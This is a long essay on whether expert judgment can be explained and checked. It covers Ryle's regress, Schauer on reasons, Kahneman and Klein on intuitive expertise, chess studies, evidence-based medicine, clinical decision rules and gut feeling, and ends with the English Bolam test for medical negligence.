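Ryle's regress threatens this view only if people have to deliberately contemplate a truth before they can use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives good reasons to doubt that they do. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that it is red without deliberately thinking about it. Carl Ginet made a similar point in 1975 about someone leaving a room. She knows that turning the knob will open the door, and she turns it automatically.

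This is a good reply to the regress as Stanley and Williamson present it, but there are other versions. In *Against Intellectualism*, Alva Noë doesn't defend Ryle's argument but suggests that a similar one succeeds. Brian Weatherson proposed one in 2017. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot has used the right piece of knowledge, and used it intelligently even if not on purpose. If that takes know-how, and know-how is always knowledge of some truth, then she has to use that knowledge intelligently too, and the regress starts again. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson can reply that checking the blind spot is evidence of her know-how without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This reply is harder to accept for a doctor who picks out the one important sign among twenty, because we would normally say that her knowledge guided her to it.

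The dispute matters less for reason-giving than one might expect, because even if expertise consists of knowing truths, experts may not be able to write them down for someone else. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim. The beginner now knows a truth about how to swim, but he may still be unable to swim. Philosophers on Stanley and Williamson's side usually answer that a swimmer knows this truth in a practical way, one she can act on. Critics object that this practical way of knowing is just know-how under another name. But even if the critics are wrong, a person must be able to swim to know the truth in this way, so a swimmer cannot convey that knowledge in a letter.

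Besson (2025), in *Knowing how to reason logically*, argues that Ryle's own account of logical competence as a skill is inadequate, partly because it can't explain how ordinary reasoners exercise their knowledge. Ryle's claim that the regress stops at a skill leaves unexplained how that skill works.

In a simple machine, we can explain what happens where the rules run out. An old-fashioned thermostat turns on the heating below 18 degrees because a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. It needs no further rule for what counts as below 18. A computer program likewise breaks a task into operations that the processor carries out without further instructions. So a system can apply a rule without another rule for applying it. Ryle and Wittgenstein would not object, since they held that following a rule has to rest on something other than another rule. But the thermostat also shows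 that what happens at that point need not be inexplicable. An engineer can explain exactly why the strip bent, and a neuroscientist may one day explain how a doctor's brain picks out a drowsy patient.

Such an explanation would still not be a complete statement of reasons. If someone bends the strip by accident and the heating comes on at 21 degrees, the engineer can explain that just as fully. To call the thermostat faulty, she has to know at what temperature the heating was supposed to come on. A patient who asks why the doctor sent her home wants to know whether the decision was right, and she can't learn that from a description of its causes.

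### A reason commits the person who gives it

A stated reason leaves out part of what guided a decision, but it also applies to other decisions. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed this point in "Giving Reasons" (1995) and illustrated it with everyday cases in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because her patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe one to every such patient, though other reasons may outweigh it. The California Supreme Court held that a landowner's sand pile, under which a boy had suffocated, was not an "attractive nuisance" (a hazard likely to tempt children), and its reason applied to sand piles in general. Schauer concludes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision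 it supports.

Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on the reason, so whoever gives it is committed to following it in later cases unless she can point to a relevant difference. Courts don't always honour this commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the United States Supreme Court refused to enforce private agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that when a court enforces private discrimination, the state is discriminating. That reason would also have applied to wills with racial conditions and to owners who used trespass law to exclude people because of their race, but Schauer points out that the Court was unwilling to apply it to those cases.

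The same thing can happen on a ward. A doctor writes that she admitted a patient because the patient was drowsy. The next day she sees a student who is drowsy because he stayed up all night revising, and she wants to send him home. She has to give a reason for treating him differently, such as his lack of sleep. But that reason would also commit her to sending home a drowsy patient who is short of sleep and has meningitis. The doctor meets such exceptions one patient at a time, and could hardly have listed them all in advance.

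Judges face a similar difficulty. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), agrees with Schauer that a judge who concentrates on one dispute may treat its facts as more typical than they are, and so give a reason that suits that dispute but works badly in later cases. She thinks studying earlier decisions offers some protection because it shows the judge a wider range of cases, though she has no data on how much it helps.

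The doctor could avoid nearly all commitment by writing that she admitted the patient because of "how she looked". No later patient will look exactly the same, so the doctor remains free to decide as she likes, but a reviewer has almost nothing to assess. Some philosophers would sympathise with her. Thornton describes one approach to medicine, which gives weight to patients' values, as a form of particularism, the view that value judgments can't be reduced to a code. A particularist might say that drowsiness favours admission in one patient and means nothing in another who has just taken a sleeping pill. Schauer's account can accommodate this, because the commitment is only presumptive. To treat the second patient differently, the doctor has to mention the sleeping pill, but she doesn't need a theory of drowsiness.

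### How much is enough?

If the regress is sound, every statement of reasons rests on some judgment that it doesn't include. Another statement might include that judgment, so it doesn't follow that there is some judgment that no statement could include. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. The hospital's first rule didn't define "seriously unwell", but its second rule did.

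So a doctor whose colleague asks why she called the patient drowsy is in the same position as the tax inspector, and can't excuse herself from answering by saying that judgment goes beyond rules. She may not know what she was responding to, but whether she does is a psychological question that the regress argument can't settle.

Wittgenstein said that an explanation serves to prevent misunderstandings that would otherwise arise, and that it doesn't have to prevent every one we can imagine. A signpost is good enough if it normally gets people where they are going. By that standard, "drowsy" may be enough for a colleague on the same ward, while a review panel may want to know how fast the patient was breathing and when the doctor counted the breaths.

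A hospital could ask clinicians to write a short note at the time of a decision and to answer further questions when a reader has a specific doubt. This duty would be finite, because a reviewer checking whether a patient should have gone home would resolve her real doubts long before she had asked every possible question.

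## When is an unexplained expert judgment reliable?

When a reviewer asks a doctor why she called a patient drowsy, she may be able to say only that the patient looked wrong to her. The reviewer still has to decide whether to rely on her, and for decades two groups of psychologists would have given him opposite advice. One group collected cases in which experts did worse than a simple formula. The other studied firefighters, nurses and chess players whose intuition seemed very good. Daniel Kahneman belonged to the first group, and Gary Klein, who interviewed the fire officers, to the second. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein set out to work out where they disagreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and found, to their surprise, that they agreed most of the time.

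### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. Both predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the judges had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

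In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing expert judgment with a formula, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in eight, and the two did equally well in the other 65. So the experts at least matched the formula in more than half of the studies. But when the two are equally accurate, an expert who can't explain her judgment is at a disadvantage, because anyone can inspect the formula.

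A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg bears more directly on tacit knowledge. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best predicted the clinician's judgments, whether or not they were right. When he applied these formulas to new cases, almost every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

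Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible explanation, which is that people are inconsistent and may judge the same case differently on another day. If a clinician's departures from her own formula have nothing to do with what is wrong with the patient, then

r(clinician, truth) = r(formula, truth) × r(clinician, formula)

where r is a correlation. Suppose that the formula's correlation with the true diagnosis is 0.5 and the clinician's correlation with her formula is 0.8. Her own correlation with the truth is then only 0.4.

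Any knowledge that a clinician used but couldn't put into words would show up in her departures from the formula. Diagnoses improved when Goldberg removed those departures, so for this task they were mostly noise. The result is weaker evidence about a nurse at a bedside, because Goldberg's clinicians never met the patients and saw only the 11 numbers that the formula used.

### Stable cues and prompt feedback

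Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition and argue that it can develop only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what will happen or to what an action will achieve. The expert must also have had enough practice to learn these cues, with quick, unambiguous feedback. She doesn't have to know what the cues are, but it must be possible in principle to specify them, so a researcher could look for them.

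Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, a strong opponent soon punishes a bad move, and a serious player plays thousands of games. Anaesthesia comes close, because patients respond to the drugs fairly predictably and the anaesthetist can watch a patient's blood pressure fall within minutes of giving one.

Radiology has valid cues too, since shadows on an X-ray carry information about disease, but radiologists get poor feedback. A radiologist who calls an image clear may never hear that the patient went to another hospital a year later with a tumour. Kahneman drew this contrast between the two specialties in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). A hospital can partly make up for the missing feedback by having radiologists read old images for which later tests have settled the diagnosis.

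Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years studying experts' forecasts of political and economic events, and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

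That is persuasive for events that depend on one person, but less so for something like population ageing, which demographers can foresee decades ahead. Tetlock's result also doesn't show by itself that the world was unpredictable. A forecaster who has to wait ten years to find out whether she was right has little chance to learn, so she might do badly even if good cues existed. It is often hard to know how predictable an environment is until someone has managed to predict it.

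Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from them. He gives the example of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, and he spread the disease because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them fell ill, so his record must have looked excellent to him. A milder version of this problem is common in medicine, since a doctor who admits and treats every child who worries her doesn't find out which of them would have recovered at home.

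The evidence for skilled intuition is stronger in some fields than in others. Chess players have ratings based on wins and losses, but researchers who study firefighters usually identify the experts by asking their colleagues. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler count superior performance that an expert can reproduce as one element of expertise, and note that some researchers rely on credentials or reputation instead. A fire chief may be much better than other chiefs and still do worse than a formula would, if someone could build one.

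### What strong chess players gain by thinking

Researchers can measure how good a chess player's first impressions are because a program can score every move. If masters relied almost entirely on recognising patterns, their moves should be nearly as good when they have to play fast.

Some early studies suggested that this was so. In one, three masters played about as well in blitz games, which allow each player a few minutes in all, as in slow games, while three weaker players got worse. But the expert who graded the moves could not tell the two groups apart even in the slow games, so his grades were probably too crude to detect a decline. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon looked at Garry Kasparov's results when he played several masters or grandmasters at once and had less time for each move. His performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646, which they considered a small drop. Under the formula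 behind chess ratings, a player who is D points stronger than his opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 104 this comes to about 0.65, so Kasparov at his normal pace could expect to take about 65% of the points against a player as strong as he was in simultaneous matches. Critics pointed out that the lower rating would have put him around 60th in the world.

*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports a larger comparison, from a tournament in Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands. Twenty grandmasters played both slow games, with an average of three minutes a move, and blitz games, with 7.5 seconds. For each of 104 pairs of games between the same opponents, a program compared every move it scored with the best one available. Players chose an inferior move 20% of the time in slow games and 27% in blitz. Their mistakes were also larger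 in blitz, so the average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn.

Vidulich and Tsang take this as evidence against the view that expertise is mainly intuitive, and it does show that thinking matters even for the best players in the world. But by the same figures, the program could find no better move than the player's 73% of the time when players had 7.5 seconds a move, compared with 80% when they had three minutes. Another study they review found that players' ranking in blitz tournaments accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variation in their ranking by slow play. Fast play apparently reveals most of the difference between players, although everyone plays worse when short of time.

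In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in a tactical position while thinking aloud. They then compared the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. Stronger players stuck with their first move in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of hard ones, while weaker players did so in 50% and 25%. In both groups, the final moves were better than the first ones.

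The first move a player mentions may not be a first impression, though. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, object that players typically spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose anything. That makes the experiment a poor measure of pure intuition, but it hardly weakens the case for deliberation, since players had probably done some of their thinking before they named a move.

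Chassy and colleagues tested intuition more directly. They showed 63 chess players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, a position for five seconds and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale who stood better and by how much. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in players' errors. Rating a position is closer to the doctor's task than choosing a move is, because she too has to judge at a glance how much trouble someone is in. All the players were less accurate when there were more pieces on the board.

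In chess, first impressions also seem to be better than second thoughts only at a high level of skill. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) studied 34 players, including grandmasters, and found that the first move they thought of tended to be better than later ones. Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026) and found no clear advantage for the first move. These players kept it as their final choice 37% of the time. Both studies used only four positions.

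Some kinds of expertise may offer less to deliberate about than others. A chess player can work out what happens if she takes the bishop, but someone judging whether a designer handbag is genuine has no moves to calculate. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two laboratory experiments, one on basketball and one on handbags, in which intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. So it is reasonable to ask a doctor to think again before acting on an impression, but how much this helps depends on whether she has anything to work out.

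### Feeling sure

A reviewer can't safely judge the doctor's reliability by asking how confident she is. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching a candidate in field tests and interviewing him, he felt strongly that he knew how the man would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

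A judgment feels certain when the evidence for it is consistent, but consistent evidence can still be unreliable. Suppose a doctor finds the same alarming history in the referral letter, the ambulance notes and the mother's account. The history will seem well supported, but if the history in the letter and the notes also came from the mother, she is the only source.

Fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, can mislead in a similar way. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones, even though checking the answer takes a few seconds. A wrong answer that comes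 quickly feels much like a right one, because people can't observe which process produced it.

In some professions, an expert's confidence is some evidence that her judgment is reliable. Weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to give opinions outside their field, probably because they get clear feedback and suffer for their errors. Experts can also be good at noticing that a case is unusual, as the officer in the hot, quiet house did. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which compares chess players' moves with a program's, suggests that strong players quickly sense which positions need longer thought. In these cases the expert notices something odd about the situation, which is different from examining her own hunch and finding it trustworthy.

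### Good at one question and guessing at the next

The two conditions apply to individual tasks, and most professions involve many. In a 1992 review of research on experts, James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people performed well, such as livestock judging and accounting, and others in which they performed poorly, such as clinical psychology and stockbroking. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good at judging whether customers will pay their bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule.

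Kahneman and Klein don't always apply their own account consistently. They describe medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, and say formulas succeed because people have difficulty with weak and noisy cues. But in Grove's review, the tasks on which formulas had their largest advantage included diagnosing throat infections and gut disorders, which are ordinary medicine, so "medicine" is too broad a category for deciding whether a judgment is reliable.

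An expert rarely notices when she moves from one kind of task to another. A financial analyst may have a good sense of whether a company will sell its products. If someone asks her whether its shares are underpriced, she uses the same knowledge and the question feels familiar, but other investors know these things too and the price already reflects them. An anaesthetist who is excellent at keeping a patient stable may have no special insight into whether an elderly man will be confused a month after his operation, because other doctors are treating him by then and the anaesthetist may never learn the outcome.

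### What silence tells a reviewer

An expert's inability to explain a judgment is very weak evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein say that skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them, and that unskilled judges are even less likely to know where their judgments come from. Suppose, for example, that experts can't explain 80% of their skilled intuitions and 90% of their unskilled ones. A reviewer who thought an intuition was equally likely to be skilled or unskilled should lower the chance that it was skilled from 50% to 47% if the expert can't explain it. That change is too small to affect most decisions, and it doesn't support experts who present their inability to explain a judgment as a sign of deep knowledge.

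An expert's explanation can change a listener's confidence in the judgment more if the listener can check it. If a doctor says that a patient was breathing fast and the chart shows a normal rate, the listener has found a mistake. A reason that only sounds plausible is much weaker evidence, since people who chose between identical stockings also gave plausible reasons for their choice.

He would learn more by asking how many such patients the doctor has seen and whether she usually found out what happened to them. The same questions give a mixed result for the nurse who stopped her patient from walking to the toilet. Fainting probably does have visible warning signs, and a nurse who helps patients out of bed learns within a minute or so whether she was right to let them stand. But this nurse had just graduated and had had little time to learn the signs. She also didn't find out when she had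 kept a patient in bed who would have walked safely.

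## What did evidence-based medicine change about clinical judgment?

Asking doctors for their record is fairly new in medicine. Until late in the twentieth century, a junior doctor who was unsure about a patient could think back over her own cases, reason from biology, open a textbook or ask a local expert, whose word carried great weight. The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, most of whose members were doctors at McMaster University in Canada, set out to change this. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992) explains what the group wanted through the case of a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure. His examination and brain scan are normal, and he is very worried about having another seizure.

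In "the way of the past", the junior doctor asks a more senior one about a patient's risk of another seizure and is told that it is high, but not how high. She tells the patient, who goes home vaguely frightened. In "the way of the future", she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a library search, finds 25 articles, and picks one that meets the criteria she has learned for a sound study of prognosis. She can now tell the patient that his risk is 43% to 51% within a year and 51% to 60% within three years. She can also tell him that after 18 months without a seizure his risk will probably be below 20%, and advise him to ask then whether he still needs his medication.

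The senior doctor was right, since a risk of about one in two is high. But nobody could have checked his answer, and it gave the patient no idea when he could stop worrying.

The Working Group thought that doctors had been too ready to treat unsystematic experience, or an understanding of how a disease works, as sufficient grounds for a decision. But they still called clinical instincts a necessary part of competence, especially in diagnosis, and accepted that many aspects of practice will never be adequately tested. They also wanted students to watch gifted diagnosticians at work, and those diagnosticians to analyze their own reasoning as far as they could.

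The biggest change was in how teachers were supposed to give reasons. One of the group's examples is a patient who has had a heart attack and has a 4% risk of another major event in the next year. Trials suggest that aspirin cuts this risk by a quarter, so the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one event is

1 / (0.04 × 0.25) = 100

Aspirin is cheap and fairly safe, so the teacher recommends it. Another patient has pneumonia, and the teacher recommends ten days of antibiotics. Nobody has studied how long the treatment should last, so he tells his students that ten days is arbitrary and that a somewhat shorter or longer course would be equally reasonable. A teacher in the old style could easily have found a biological argument for ten days, and the students would have learned it as a fact.

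The group conceded that it had no proof patients do better when doctors train this way, and that nobody was likely to run the long trial that could provide it.

### From a trial to a patient

Evidence-based medicine ranks evidence by how well it protects against error. Thornton describes the usual order, with pooled analyses of randomised trials at the top, descriptive studies lower down and respected authority at the bottom. Randomised trials rank high because doctors who choose which patients get a new drug may pick the healthier ones, making the drug look better than it is. This order applies to treatments. *Evidence based medicine* (Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1996) pointed out that a question about prognosis calls for a study that follows patients from an early stage of their disease, and that a treatment that rescues people from an otherwise fatal condition may need no trial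 at all.

Few doctors have time to read the trials, so most of this evidence is supposed to reach them through guidelines. *Exploring How Evidence is Used in Care Through an Organizational Ethnography* outlines an idealised process in which experts appraise the research, compare and combine it, and rewrite it as recommendations. Every stage requires judgment. The researchers who run a trial of aspirin decide which patients to enrol and which outcomes to count. Whoever pools the trials decides which are similar enough to combine. Thornton notes that a second trial adds little if it is nearly identical to the first and nothing if it is too different, and no rule determines how much difference is too much. A guideline panel then has to weigh the heart attacks that aspirin prevents against the bleeding it causes, which is partly a question of values.

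The doctor makes the final judgment. The Working Group admitted that most patients to whom doctors want to apply a trial's results could not have joined the trial, because they are too old or too sick or have other illnesses. *Problems in the ‘evidence’ of ‘evidence-based medicine’* similarly argues that trials show how well a treatment works for an "average" patient, not for groups that differ in, say, the severity of their symptoms. In the aspirin example, if a patient's risk is 1% instead of 4%, and aspirin still cuts it by a quarter, doctors have to treat 400 such patients to prevent one event. The same trial then makes a much weaker case for the drug, so someone has to estimate the individual patient's risk.

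### A rule for chest pain

Sometimes a rule can do part of that estimating. Emergency doctors often can't tell whether a patient with chest pain is in danger, so many of the people they admit to heavily monitored cardiac beds turn out not to need them. In 1996 Lee Goldman and colleagues published a rule, developed and checked on more than 15,000 patients, for predicting major heart complications in the next 72 hours. According to *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* (2003), it uses the electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and three other facts: whether the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 100, whether the doctor hears crackles above the bases of both lungs, and whether the patient has known unstable heart disease. The rule sorts patients into four groups, from high to very low risk.

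Brendan Reilly and colleagues tested a version of the rule at Cook County Hospital, a large public hospital in Chicago. *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002) compares patients assessed before the hospital adopted the rule with those assessed afterwards.

| | Doctors without the rule, 1997 | Doctors with the rule, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 207 | 1,008 |
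| With major complications, and sent to a monitored cardiac bed | 8 of 9 (89%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| Without major complications, and sent to an observation unit or ordinary ward | 42 of 198 (21%) | 350 of 973 (36%) |

The 89% for the unaided doctors is based on nine patients. One more mistake would have lowered it to 78%, so the study can't show whether the rule made patients safer. The saving in beds is much better established (15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 21), and all of it came from patients at very low risk. The study compared doctors who had a rule with doctors who did not, whereas the studies that Meehl and Grove collected compared formulas with experts. The doctors with the rule ignored it in about 17% of cases. They spared beds less often in those cases (27%, against 38% when they used the rule), but they may have ignored it for the patients who were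 hardest to assess.

Goldman's team based their rule on what happened to patients, so the rule doesn't put into words what cardiologists know. It replaces part of their judgment with something easier to check. A doctor still has to suspect a heart problem, read the electrocardiogram, recognise the crackles and notice what else is wrong. In an earlier test at the same hospital, Reilly and Durairaj, in *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule*, found that 27% of the very-low-risk patients had other illnesses that required treatment in hospital. None of these very-low-risk patients had a major heart complication, so the rule was right about their heart risk, but sending them all home because of it would have been a serious mistake.

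The form doctors filled in at Cook County had space to explain any decision that differed from the rule's recommendation. Explaining only those decisions is much less demanding than justifying every admission from scratch. It also makes the reasons easier to assess, because a reviewer knows what the rule predicted and only has to judge whether the explanation justifies a different decision.

### Does expertise decide when the evidence applies?

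Many doctors feared that guidelines would reduce their work to following recipes, or "cookbook medicine". Mark Tonelli raised a philosophical version of this worry in 1998. According to *In the Literature* (2011), he argued that evidence-based medicine fails to account for intangible features of the individual case and so cannot replace clinical judgment.

Sackett and colleagues had already agreed with much of this. They defined evidence-based medicine as "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients, and said that practising it means combining that evidence with clinical expertise. They held that doctors need this expertise to decide whether the evidence applies to a patient at all. They also told doctors who feared cookbook medicine that advocates of evidence-based medicine would join them in opposing it.

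The definition is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the doctor's judgment. A doctor who dislikes a guideline can always say that her patient is different, and the definition provides no way to tell a good exception from an old habit.

Thornton thinks that judgment of this kind is unavoidable, and he uses Collins's study of the laser builders to show why. Collins noticed that some wires in a new laser were thinner than in the laser the physicist was copying, and suspected that this was important. The physicist rightly ignored the difference. Nobody could have given him a complete list of the differences that didn't matter, because the list would be endless. A doctor has the same difficulty when she compares her patient with the people in a trial. She ignores the patient's eye colour and pays attention to his kidneys, but no guideline lists everything she may ignore.

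But when the physicist turned the laser on, he found out whether he had ignored the right things. A doctor who withholds aspirin because her patient seems frail is also making a prediction, that aspirin would be more likely to cause bleeding in him than in other patients. Although she can't test this on him alone, researchers can test it on a thousand frail patients. If she is right, the next guideline should take frailty into account.

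That reply is weaker when a patient is unusual in several ways at once, since there may never be a thousand patients like him. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* (2026) uses Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to discuss this step from a group to an individual. It quotes researchers who had estimated the general chance that a child with a certain history and certain signs had suffered abuse. They called applying the figure to a particular child "a very delicate task", which depended on what else the clinician knew about the child and the family. That seems right, so even a perfect statistical study would leave the clinician with something to explain. Still, much of what she knows about a family is ordinary information she can write down, such as who was at home that night. When no study covers the patient, we can also study the doctor by counting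 how often she was right when she made exceptions.

### Guidelines in the head

People who argue over when doctors should depart from guidelines assume that doctors consult them. John Gabbay and Andrée le May spent two years, on and off, watching doctors and nurses at a well-regarded general practice in the south of England, and checked their findings at an inner-city practice in the north. In *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”* (2004), they report that they never saw anyone go through the steps of finding, appraising and applying research. The doctors didn't read guidelines during consultations either, except to point at a laminated one on the wall while explaining something to a patient or to the researchers. One said that when a new guideline came in the post, he leafed through it to check that nothing major in his practice needed to change.

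The doctors Gabbay and le May studied relied on "mindlines", guidelines that clinicians carry in their heads and that their colleagues keep reinforcing. Mindlines come from training, experience, a little reading and a lot of talk. For example, one practice's policy on statins began when doctors informally compared their own decisions. One partner then reviewed how the practice was using the drugs, the others argued about it, and somebody agreed to read up on the details. Once the partners trusted a colleague's expertise in an area, they rarely if ever asked whether research supported his views.

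When Gabbay and le May asked doctors why they had treated a patient a certain way, the doctors often referred vaguely to those meetings. The reason may have been good, but it was spread among several people, and the doctor being asked knew only that his colleagues had agreed. This is close to Collins's collective tacit knowledge, except that someone who had attended the meetings could have written down much of the reasoning.

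Mindlines are useful because no general practitioner can review the research on every complaint, and a group that argues about its habits will catch some individual errors. Greenhalgh (2002) defends experienced doctors' intuition as rapid, subtle and not unscientific, and contrasts it with the "evidence-burdened" approach of novices who depend on protocols. But a group can also share a mistake. Gabbay and le May admit that mindlines may look like a dangerous shortcut, and suggest concentrating training in research methods on the colleagues everyone else asks for advice. *The use of tacit and explicit knowledge in public health* warns that tacit knowledge can be bad, that it can keep practitioners from accepting new research, and that it needs critical appraisal as much as a published study does. Gabbay and le May's study of two English practices shows how good doctors work, but it didn't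 measure whether their patients did better or worse as a result.

Researchers still use the idea of mindlines. Wieringa and Greenhalgh (2015), in *10 years of mindlines*, reviewed 340 papers that discussed it, some of which dismissed mindlines as harmful. *Clinicians’ decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth* (2026) applies the idea to interviews with British clinicians. The researchers hoped to learn how bedside decision-support tools could fit into the way clinicians already make decisions.

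### Treating a gut feeling as a test

A doctor's feeling that a child is seriously ill is about as far from a written guideline as medicine gets, and yet researchers can evaluate it in the same way as a blood test. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which says how much more common a sign is in people who have a disease than in people who don't. In the Flemish study by Van den Bruel and colleagues, it was 25.5 for children whose illness had seemed mild. Six of those children had a serious infection and 3,363 did not, and multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds once the doctor has the feeling:

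(6/3,363) × 25.5 ≈ 1/22

The chance that the child is seriously ill rises from about one in 560 to one in 23. For comparison, about one in 20 children who come to primary care with a temperature of 40°C or more has a serious infection, and a doctor could mention a temperature of 40°C in a referral letter without embarrassment.

Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that doctors treat a gut feeling as an obligation to examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague and tell the parents what to watch for. Doctors can do all this without explaining the feeling, but they have to take it seriously, which they don't always do. Doctors in the study did not refer nine children with serious infections at the first visit, even though they had a gut feeling about four of them.

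Research can also reveal mistakes in intuition. The Flemish doctors were less likely to have a gut feeling that something was wrong when a child had diarrhoea, although in a young child it can be a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that doctors may misunderstand what diarrhoea means. A doctor could not have discovered this just by examining her own sense of calm about a child.

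The figure of 25.5 does not hold in every setting, however. At a hospital emergency department where 46 of 162 feverish children had a serious bacterial infection, a gut feeling was only about three times as common among the infected children as among the others. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that reassurance was more useful there, as a sign that the child did not have such an infection. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a large English study of children with coughs and other respiratory infections, the feeling made clinicians more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, it did not predict which children would come back in a worse state. Perhaps it added nothing to the signs that clinicians had already recorded. Or the feeling may have been right, but the extra treatment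 kept those children from getting worse.

### Exceptions on the record

Some recent writers want guidelines to leave doctors more discretion. *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are ‘Conditional’* (2024) contrasts guideline developers, who often focus on one well-defined choice at a time, with practitioners, who have to consider everything about a patient together. If every recommendation is conditional, as the title claims, doctors will have to make many exceptions, and a hospital needs a way to tell whether those exceptions are good.

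In a Chicago study published in 2010, Stephen Persell and colleagues used an electronic record system that prompted doctors to enter a reason when they departed from a guideline, for example on diabetes or heart failure. Other doctors reviewed the medical reasons and judged 94% of these exceptions appropriate, as Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* reports. Reviewing the rest could expose what Persell and colleagues called "myths and misconceptions". According to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified*, they cautioned that the results might differ where doctors' pay depended on following the guidelines, and that the review took too much effort to keep up in its existing form.

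The 94% is a good result for clinical judgment, but it measures only whether the stated reasons were medically sound. A doctor who forgot to order a test and thought of a sound reason only when the computer prompted for one would have passed. The reviewers also didn't find out whether the patients were better off, which would have required following them for years.

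## How do courts judge medical decisions they lack the skill to make?

The reviewers in Persell's study were doctors, so they could tell whether a colleague's reason for ignoring a guideline made medical sense, but a judge hearing a negligence claim usually can't. She has to decide, often years later, whether a doctor took reasonable care, and the expert witnesses disagree. Since 1957, English judges have dealt with this mainly by asking whether other doctors would accept what the doctor did.

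### The Bolam test

John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital in 1954. The treatment sets off a convulsion, and Bolam's fractured his pelvis. The doctor had not given him a relaxant drug, the nurses had not held him down, and nobody had warned him that he might break a bone. Doctors disagreed about whether any of this was wrong. Some always gave relaxants, others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death, and some believed that holding a patient down made fractures more likely. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have done something else.

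The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed this Bolam test in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, reported in 1985. Two consultants thought a patient probably had tuberculosis but worried it might be Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They performed an exploratory operation without waiting weeks for a test result, and it damaged a nerve that controls the vocal cords. She turned out to have tuberculosis. The trial judge preferred the evidence of the patient's expert, who thought the operation unnecessary. The Lords held that a judge can't find a doctor negligent merely because the judge prefers one respectable body of medical opinion to another.

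Under these rulings, the doctor who made the decision doesn't have to explain it well. Suppose a doctor sends a child home because he "looked all right", and the child turns out to have meningitis. A paediatrician can testify that many competent doctors would have sent home a child with the same temperature and breathing rate. That testimony may justify the decision without explaining how the doctor reached it, since the doctor may have relied on something else. The Bolam test therefore protects both skilled doctors who can't put their skill into words and careless ones who happened to do what a careful doctor would have done.

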